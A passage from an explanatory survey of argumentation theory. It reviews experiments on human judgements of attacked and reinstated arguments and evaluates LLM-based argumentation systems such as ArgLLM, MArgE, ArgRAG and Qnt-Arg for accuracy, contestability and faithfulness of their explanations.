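| Two graphs with the same shape get the same ranking | 24.9 | 63.5 |
| An unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one | 47.3 | 73.0 |
| An unattacked argument gets the highest rating | 38.8 | 57.2 |

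The drawing improved compliance with every principle, but participants still often withheld the highest rating from unattacked arguments. One such argument was that the tennis association should give young players more money because sponsors have too much influence. A person may reasonably find this unconvincing even without seeing a counterargument.

Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, found no such benefit among 1,048 people, mostly in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated one set of three arguments. In one version, argument A is that it will not rain today, B is that it will rain because of all the clouds, and C is that these are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain. The other version appealed to people's preference for natural things, with arguments about natural and laboratory-made water.

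The researchers counted an answer as compliant with reinstatement if it rated C at least as high as A, and A higher than B. Only 10% to 17% of each group complied, and between 44% and 70% rated the unattacked C above the other two. The drawing had no significant effect on either result.

Petrović and colleagues point out that the Belgrade students had a tutorial and several tasks to practise on. Their own participants had no tutorial and took 100 seconds on average. A drawing may therefore help only people who have learned to read it, but neither study compared participants with and without a tutorial.

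The low compliance with reinstatement need not contradict the Dubai results, because the two studies measured different things. Rahwan and colleagues compared A with its own earlier rating, while the 2024 study compared A with B. In the weather example without a drawing, A, a claim given without a reason, had an average rating of 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for B and 4.1 for C. An argument that starts out weak can recover from an attack and still rank below its attacker, as gradual semantics with unequal base strengths allow.

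### Other explanations for the partial recovery

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (2021), Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the first Dubai experiment online. They recruited 130 people for each of three versions, and roughly 100 completed each. In the version closest to the original, confidence in A's conclusion was 5.61 when A stood alone and 5.21 after it was defended, so a small sample does not explain the partial recovery.

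Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that hearing one objection leads people to think of others that nobody has answered. If so, the gap might disappear when participants see all three arguments at once. The gap remained, with an average rating of 5.12. In the third version, participants first read general rules, for example that a car's battery is working if somebody changed it that day. This raised confidence before the attack and after the defence, but A still did not recover fully.

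Some researchers cite the partial recovery as evidence for the general principle that, other things being equal, an argument with fewer attackers is better. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues reply that the experiments compare an argument only with itself, before and after an attack. At best, they support the narrower claim that an argument is better off unattacked than attacked and defended. The Belgrade experiment compared different arguments in the same graph, and the students preferred the unattacked argument less than half the time without a drawing.

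Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because participants may not have seen the attacks as the experimenters did. B attacks A by concluding that the battery is working, which contradicts A's premise. The contradiction is mutual, so a reader may think that A also attacks B. Before their 2018 study, Cramer and Guillaume showed the Dubai arguments to 27 students and 14 experts in argumentation. Only 17% of the students' answers and 44% of the experts' identified the intended one-way attacks as one-way.

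If B and C attack each other, grounded semantics accepts none of the three arguments, and A belongs to only one of the two preferred extensions. Lower confidence in A would then be consistent with Dung's theory. The bridge case has the same problem, because leaving out B′ makes the attack on B look one-way.

Participants may also have doubted C. Even if the garage was closed, somebody could have changed the battery at home, so B keeps some of its force. Likewise, in the Bayesian calculation for the bridge, the driver's report makes it less likely that the bridge is open, even when the driver was probably at the other crossing. Incomplete recovery can be the correct response to an uncertain defence and need not come from a general dislike of attacked arguments.

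Background knowledge can also make people's judgements differ from the theory. One argument in the 2018 study was that Donald Trump had shot a lion, based on a news report. It was accepted under every semantics once another argument defended it, but only 40% of participants accepted it. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren had found the same problem in a 2014 experiment on Prakken and Sartor's system. Vesic and colleagues report that people's judgements matched the theory in most cases, and that the significant exceptions seemed to come from knowledge that the formal version left out.

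### Can behaviour count against a norm?

Rahwan and colleagues argue that researchers already rely on intuition when deciding which semantics they prefer. Those who argue from examples do so openly, and those who argue from principles do so when they choose the principles. If intuitions count as evidence, it is hard to see why only those of a few specialists should count. Behaviour is also worth studying if, as Pollock holds, internalised rules guide human reasoning, because people's careful judgements may then reveal the rules of good reasoning.

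The strongest argument against revising the rules whenever they conflict with human judgement is a comparison with probability. People make systematic mistakes about probabilities, but nobody takes this as a reason to revise probability theory. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues add that Rahwan and colleagues do not explain when a mismatch should change the theory and when it should change how people argue. If every mismatch changed the theory, we could never use it to show that someone had reasoned badly.

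This comparison is strongest where a norm has support apart from intuition. Someone whose degrees of belief violate the probability rules may accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The requirement that accepted conclusions be consistent also does not depend on survey results. But there is no comparable proof that a ring of three witnesses should leave all of them undecided, as under preferred semantics, instead of allowing any one of them to be believed, as under CF2. On such questions, the judgements of people who have understood the case deserve some weight.

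Human judgements and formal requirements can favour different rules. CF2 predicted the students' answers better than preferred semantics did, but Cramer and Guillaume note that it violates closure when applied to structured arguments. A reasoner who uses it may accept conclusions without accepting what strictly follows from them. The students judged whom to trust on an island, not whether to give up closure, so their answers are a reason to look for a rule that treats odd rings as CF2 does and also satisfies closure.

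The choice of which judgements to count also matters. Among the Belgrade students who saw the drawings, those who did better on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers also tended to follow the principles more closely (a correlation of 0.34). This suggests that some violations are slips that people would correct on reflection, though careful students may instead be better at working out what the experimenter wants.

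Prakken gives experiments a more modest role. A norm should use concepts that people find natural, because otherwise they cannot follow it, but it can differ from what they do. But people's actual reactions are what matter for a program that tries to persuade them. Rahwan and colleagues advise against having such a program raise an objection to its own argument, even one it can answer, because the argument will not fully recover. A program that advises the traveller should instead mention the driver's report, since the traveller may have a good reason to doubt that the driver was at another crossing.

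## Using argumentation with language models

In the experiments on human judgement, researchers wrote the arguments. Since 2024, several groups have used large language models to write them instead. A model can produce reasons for and against almost any claim, but the reasons it gives for an answer may not have influenced that answer. These groups therefore use a formal semantics to calculate the verdict from the reasons, so anyone can check the calculation.

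### Four stages

Han and colleagues divide such systems into four stages:

1. Construction: a model writes arguments or takes them from documents, and identifies attacks and supporting relations.
2. Assessment: each argument gets a strength, or some arguments get priority over others.
3. Formal reasoning: a semantics computes scores or an extension.
4. Decision: a fixed rule or a model turns the result into an answer.

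*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLM, in which a single model writes and rates the arguments for and against a claim. In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), several models write the arguments and another model rates them. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved documents as the arguments. Han and colleagues summarise two further systems, LLM-ASPIC+ (2025) and ArgCheck (2026), which use a semantics only to select information for a model that then gives the answer. LLM-ASPIC+ extracts preferences between rules, and ArgCheck collects evidence and ranks its sources.

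| System | Input to the formal stage | What the formal stage computes | What gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | arguments and ratings from one model | a score for the claim, usually with DF-QuAD | a threshold of 0.5 |
| MArgE | arguments from several models, ratings from another | a score for the claim, usually with DF-QuAD | a threshold of 0.5 |
| ArgRAG | retrieved passages and the relations a model finds between them | a score for the claim, with quadratic energy | a threshold of 0.5 |
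| LLM-ASPIC+ | rules and preferences between them | the grounded extension | a language model |
| ArgCheck | evidence and priorities between sources | the grounded extension | a language model |

### One claim through ArgLLM

Freedman and colleagues illustrate their method with the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". When they asked the model Mixtral directly, it answered "false", and it gave the same answer after writing out its reasoning. ArgLLM uses the same model differently:

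1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The supporting argument is that Kepler's works were once controversial. The attacking argument appeals to the lack of precise historical records.
2. In response to a separate prompt, the model rates how convincing each argument is. It gives the supporter 0.85 and the attacker 0.70. It can also rate the claim itself, which otherwise starts at 0.5.
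3. DF-QuAD combines the ratings. The supporter is ahead by 0.15, so the claim's score rises by 15% of its distance from 1. The published result is 0.75, which implies a starting score of about 0.7, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75.
4. The score is above 0.5, so the answer is "true".

Neither argument is good. A book can be controversial without being banned, and missing records are not evidence that no ban existed. A reader can see these flaws immediately, but DF-QuAD uses only the arguments' ratings.

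ArgLLM can also add a second level, with one supporter and one attacker for each of the first two arguments. This can change the answer, as the bridge case shows. Suppose a model produces the traveller's arguments for the claim "the bridge is open", which starts at 0.5. At depth one, the bulletin (0.6) supports the claim and the driver (0.7) attacks it, so the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the answer is "false". At depth two, the argument about the other crossing reduces the driver's strength to 0.14. The claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.73, and the answer becomes "true". At depth three, B′ would lower the score to about 0.53, but ArgLLM's experiments stop at depth two, so a tree of that depth would leave out B′.

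### How much the arguments contribute

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, another requires several steps of reasoning, and the third comes from medical exams. They used seven models on all three sets and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical claims, which makes 22 combinations of model and dataset. The averages over these combinations are:

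| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 67.3% |
| ArgLLM at depth one, starting from the model's own rating of the claim | 66.7% |
| ArgLLM at depth one, starting from 0.5 | 61.0% |

In the last version, the formal stage adds almost nothing, because the claim counts as true exactly when the supporter is rated higher than the attacker. The 61% therefore measures how informative the arguments and their ratings are by themselves, which is better than a coin toss but worse than the model's direct answer. Starting from the model's rating of the claim recovers most of the difference, but no argument supports that rating.

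Freedman and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of other methods and see the explanation as the added benefit. That is fair for the version that starts from the model's rating, but the version that relies only on arguments loses about six points of accuracy in exchange for its transparency.

### Using several models or retrieved documents

In MArgE, three small models each write up to three arguments about the claim and decide whether each argument supports or attacks it. They can then do the same for each of those arguments. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rates all the arguments using a list of verbal labels, which a program converts into numbers. In one example, a claim about how many Americans attend college scored 0.837, and the system correctly called it true. GPT-4o mini alone, writing out its reasoning, answered "false". Ng and colleagues report that MArgE can be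 significantly more accurate than single models, free debates between models, and existing versions of ArgLLM.

If several models give the same argument, DF-QuAD counts it several times, so MArgE can merge arguments with similar meanings. This does not catch arguments that look different but rest on the same error, which models could share if they learned from the same texts.

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026) also applied argumentation to forecasting in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*. They combined evidence from two or three argumentative agents and found that this can improve forecasts, especially with three.

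ArgRAG starts with a search that returns five or ten passages. A model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and then marks which of the remaining passages support or contradict one another. Everything starts at 0.5. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on health claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and on political claims with evidence from Reddit. With GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages, the results were:

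| Method | Health claims | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| The model without passages | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| The model reads the passages and answers | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

They also found that quadratic energy, DF-QuAD and a third gradual semantics performed almost equally well. This may be because all three formulas amount to counting votes when no passage supports or contradicts another. Each passage then keeps its strength of 0.5, and the claim reaches the threshold exactly when at least as many passages support it as contradict it. Counting votes was already more accurate than the model without passages. Adding the relations between passages improved accuracy further, particularly on the political claims, so here the structure of the graph mattered more than the formula.

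### Predicting the outcome of debates

In November 2026, Han and colleagues compared several of these methods on six debate datasets with 2,186 questions in total, using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The questions include whether a reply changed an online forum user's mind, which side of a debate changed more audience members' minds, whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia editors decided to do with an article. The researchers also used a "decision model", which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

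| Method | Accuracy over all six datasets |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, depth one | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, depth two | 64.64% |
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.38% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning step by step | 75.62% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model, direct answer | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, depth one | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, depth two | 78.41% |

Qnt-Arg, their own method, differs from ArgLLM in three ways. The model writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the debate instead of inventing one argument for each side. It rates an argument's validity separately from how much the argument bears on its target. The claim's initial score comes from the decision model's answer instead of being set to 0.5.

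At depth two, starting the claim from 0.5 instead lowered accuracy to 74.75%, merging the two kinds of rating lowered it to 76.72%, and making both changes lowered it to 72.37%. The version with both changes resembles ArgLLM except for its use of the speakers. It was almost eight points more accurate than ArgLLM but still less accurate than asking DeepSeek directly.

The arguments made the system only slightly more accurate than the answer it started from. The decision model alone was right 76.99% of the time, and Qnt-Arg improved on it by 1.42 points. When the claim started from DeepSeek's own answer, accuracy was 75.30%, 0.92 points higher than for DeepSeek's direct answers.

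An improvement of 1.42 points is 31 more correct answers. The percentages for each dataset imply that 22 of the 31 came from the Supreme Court cases, where Qnt-Arg scored 81.0%. A majority vote over five DeepSeek answers scored 83.6% on those cases.

The arguments helped most when the decision model's confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, which lowered accuracy by 0.63 points. This implies that about 1,270 answers were in the high-confidence group. On the other 900 or so, the net gain was 39 correct answers, or roughly four points. It may therefore be better to use the arguments only when confidence is low.

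The strongest evidence for the formal stage comes from a comparison in which DF-QuAD and DeepSeek were given the same arguments, relations, ratings and starting answer. DF-QuAD's calculation was right 78.41% of the time, compared with 75.07% for DeepSeek's own judgment. When DeepSeek was given only the text of the arguments, it was right 73.92% of the time.

These tests measure how well a system predicts winners, which is different from deciding what to believe. A speaker can persuade an audience with a bad argument. Dung's semantics and the gradual formulas are meant to determine what deserves acceptance, so even with a perfect graph they might predict an audience's verdict poorly. On the audience debates, Qnt-Arg and the decision model were each right only 60% of the time.

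### Why grounded semantics often changed nothing

For fact-checking, Han and colleagues built a second method, Qlt-Arg, which treats each retrieved passage as an argument. A model marks pairs of passages that contradict each other, and a decision model rates each passage's credibility. The more credible passage in a contradictory pair attacks the other. A program computes the grounded extension, and DeepSeek answers after receiving all the passages, their credibility ratings and a list of the accepted ones.

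One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article under it said that vomiting had caused a tear. Given only the passages, DeepSeek answered "yes". The decision model gave the article's text a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. When also given this information, DeepSeek correctly answered "no".

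Most questions contained no such conflict. With ten passages, the grounded extension included every passage for 73.11% of the questions in the dataset CONFACT, 81.91% in AVeriTeC and 93.50% in DeepFact-Bench. If no passage attacks another, the grounded extension includes them all, which gives DeepSeek no basis for preferring some over others.

Every attack goes from a more credible passage to a less credible one, so the graph has no cycles. Dung's four semantics all give the same result on such a graph, so choosing a different one of them would not have helped.

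Qlt-Arg also adds no attack between contradictory passages that are equally credible, so it accepts both if nothing else attacks them. Under Modgil and Prakken's definition, the passages would defeat each other.

Han and colleagues therefore also tried a filter that uses Qlt-Arg only if the grounded extension leaves out at least one passage. Otherwise, DeepSeek answers from the passages alone. The results with ten passages were:

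| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without passages | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek with passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| Decision model with passages | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Qlt-Arg without the filter | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg with the filter | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

The filter helped on AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench but hurt on CONFACT. It helped most on DeepFact-Bench with five passages, where accuracy rose from 81.00% to 87.50%. The grounded extension has excluded nothing in the cases the filter redirects, so the extra ratings and labels there did more harm than good.

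Many of the differences are small. The percentages imply that AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench each had about 200 questions, so Qlt-Arg's half-point lead over the decision model on AVeriTeC amounts to a single answer.

On CONFACT without the filter, the formal stage's list of accepted passages helped DeepSeek only when the model also received the credibility ratings behind it. Given the passages and the ratings, DeepSeek was right 78.52% of the time, and adding the list raised this to 80.33%. With the list but not the ratings, its accuracy was 76.72%, which is lower than with neither.

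ArgRAG did much worse here than in its original tests. One likely reason is that retrieved passages often misled the models in the original tests, so a method that handled them more carefully had a lot of room to improve the results. In the newer tests, reading the passages barely hurt DeepSeek's score on two datasets and raised it by ten points on AVeriTeC.

### How reliable are the ratings?

The formal stage can only be as good as the arguments, relations and strengths it receives. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks that test the skills needed to supply them, including finding arguments in a text, deciding whether one attacks another, and judging their quality. It scores most tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Without examples in the prompt, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters averaged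 0.352 on finding arguments and relations and 0.373 on judging quality. These averages suggest that the first two stages need checking, but they are not error rates for ArgLLM or ArgRAG, because they combine tasks of very different difficulty and some tasks require the model to mark exactly the right stretch of text.

Freedman and colleagues tested the model's ratings indirectly, through the accuracy of the final answers. They did not compare the ratings with human ones because they expected people to disagree about the strength of an argument. They prompted the model to give well-calibrated estimates, but this does not ensure that it did. A direct test would have people check a sample of arguments at each rating.

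Changing the source of the ratings has had mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues got better results by starting every passage at 0.5 than by using the search engine's relevance scores, which may not reflect whether a passage can be trusted. In the later fact-checking tests, replacing 0.5 with a model's ratings improved ArgRAG by 0.3 to 3.5 points with ten passages. In the debates, DeepSeek rated individual arguments better than the decision model did, although the decision model gave better direct answers.

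*ART* (2026) has a model compare arguments two at a time in a tournament and derives each argument's strength from the results. This may be easier for the model than scoring an argument on its own, where it might have to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, but a model with a consistent bias would still favour the same kind of argument in every comparison.

### Can models compute extensions themselves?

A language model could also attempt the formal stage. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested this on random graphs with 6 to 25 arguments in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*. They gave models that had not been trained on the task instructions for the labelling procedure, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole extension was right. They then trained two small models on 60,000 solved examples.

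| Model | Grounded extension correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 97% |

The errors included citing attacks that were not in the graph, misreading labels the model had already assigned, and stopping too early. Training with worked solutions helped most on graphs larger than those in the training data. On graphs with 26 to 35 arguments, Qwen2.5 found the correct grounded extension 85% of the time when its training examples gave the reason for each step, and 68% when they gave only the answers.

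These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are from 2024. Even 97% is a poor result for a task that a short program does quickly and without error. When the graph is already written down, the program is the better choice.

The skill matters more when a model has to judge a discussion that nobody has turned into a graph. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four models, also from 2024, the text of debates and asked them to rank the arguments. They compared these rankings with those that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computed from the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.11 with a plain prompt. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 0.46 on short online debates and 0.35 on the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models did worse on the two acts of the play with more than 30 arguments than on the act with 11.

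A low correlation does not necessarily mean the model reasoned badly. The researchers gave every argument the same starting score of 0.5, so QuAD ranks a foolish argument that nobody attacked above a good one that someone attacked. A model that considers the content may reasonably rank them differently, as people often do. The rankings also do not show whether a model missed an attack or misjudged its effect.

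*MultiLogicNMR(er)* (Xiu and Liu, 2025) tests models on problems with several extensions, where they must distinguish what holds in all of the extensions from what holds in at least one. The graph rankings cannot test this because they give each argument a single score.

### Disputing an argument

The main reason to use these systems is that people can contest the results. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot can write an objection, but there is no guarantee of how the chatbot will respond. With ArgLLM, they can change an argument's strength rating and recalculate the result. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the system wrongly classified a claim as false because an attacking argument was rated 0.9. A user who notices the fallacy in that argument can lower its rating to 0.5, which changes the answer to "true".

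Similarly, in the Kepler example, a user who points out that controversial books are not always banned might lower the supporting argument's score from 0.85 to 0.4. With a starting score of 0.7, the claim then falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the answer changes to "false".

Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's score, and raising one on the opposing side never increases it. The same holds for adding arguments. However, the score may stay the same. For example, if one attacker of a claim already has strength 1, changing the strength of a second attacker has no effect. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the property.

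*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a website. Users can adjust an argument's strength with a slider, add attackers and supporters, or upload documents. The app limits the graph's depth to two levels to avoid overwhelming users, but with the maximum of four attackers and four supporters per argument, the graph still has 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 nodes. Few users would read them all, so they would need help finding the important ones.

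The debate experiment shows what such help could look like. One question was whether the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport had won over more of the audience. The decision model gave this a score of 0.385, and Qnt-Arg raised it to 0.526, on the correct side of the threshold. Without two of the rebuttals, the score would have been 0.492, so a user could concentrate on those two instead of rereading the whole debate.

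Contestability is an advantage over a bare answer, but it is weaker in some systems than in others. In LLM-ASPIC+, ArgCheck and Qlt-Arg, a model gives the final answer after seeing the output of the formal stage, so even if a user gets a passage removed from the grounded extension, the model may still rely on it. The guarantee for DF-QuAD does not cover this final answer step.

ArgLLM has a related weakness when it starts from the model's rating of the claim. Suppose that rating is 0.95. Even if a user removes every supporting argument and leaves only an attacker with strength 0.4, the score is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and the answer is still "true". The user can overwrite the 0.95, but ArgLLM gives no argument for it that the user could dispute. Much of ArgLLM's accuracy comes from this starting rating, so the more accurate version is harder to contest with reasons.

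A user can also overturn a correct answer this way. To show that contestability improves decisions, researchers would have to give users a system that makes known mistakes and measure whether the users' changes fix more wrong answers than they introduce. The published experiments on ArgLLM instead measure its accuracy when nobody intervenes.

### What the graph explains

Freedman and colleagues call ArgLLM's explanations faithful because the arguments and ratings determine the answer. This is true of the formal stage, where anyone with the graph can repeat the calculation and get the same score. No one can check a model's written reasoning this way, because the steps it writes down may not be the ones that led to its answer.

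The graph does not show why the model wrote those arguments or gave one of them 0.85. A model that was already likely to answer "true" might write a better supporting argument and give it a higher rating. The graph would then make it look as if the arguments had led to a conclusion that the model had reached in some other way. Having a different model rate the arguments, as in MArgE, reduces the risk that a model overrates its own arguments, but the second model's ratings are just as unexplained.

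In the Kepler example, Mixtral answered "false" when asked directly, but the graph built from its own arguments gave "true". The graph therefore cannot explain how the model reached its direct answer. It records a different procedure, which used the model as a source of arguments and ratings. That record may be enough to justify a decision to others, provided the decision really follows the graph, but it is not enough to show what the model is doing internally.

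To test how far the ratings depend on the arguments, researchers could replace a supporting argument with an irrelevant one of similar length and style and see whether the rating falls. They could also check whether the model's direct answer predicts the ratings better than independent reviewers' judgements of the arguments do. If it does, the ratings mostly repeat the model's initial opinion, and disputing the arguments would not address the reason for the answer.
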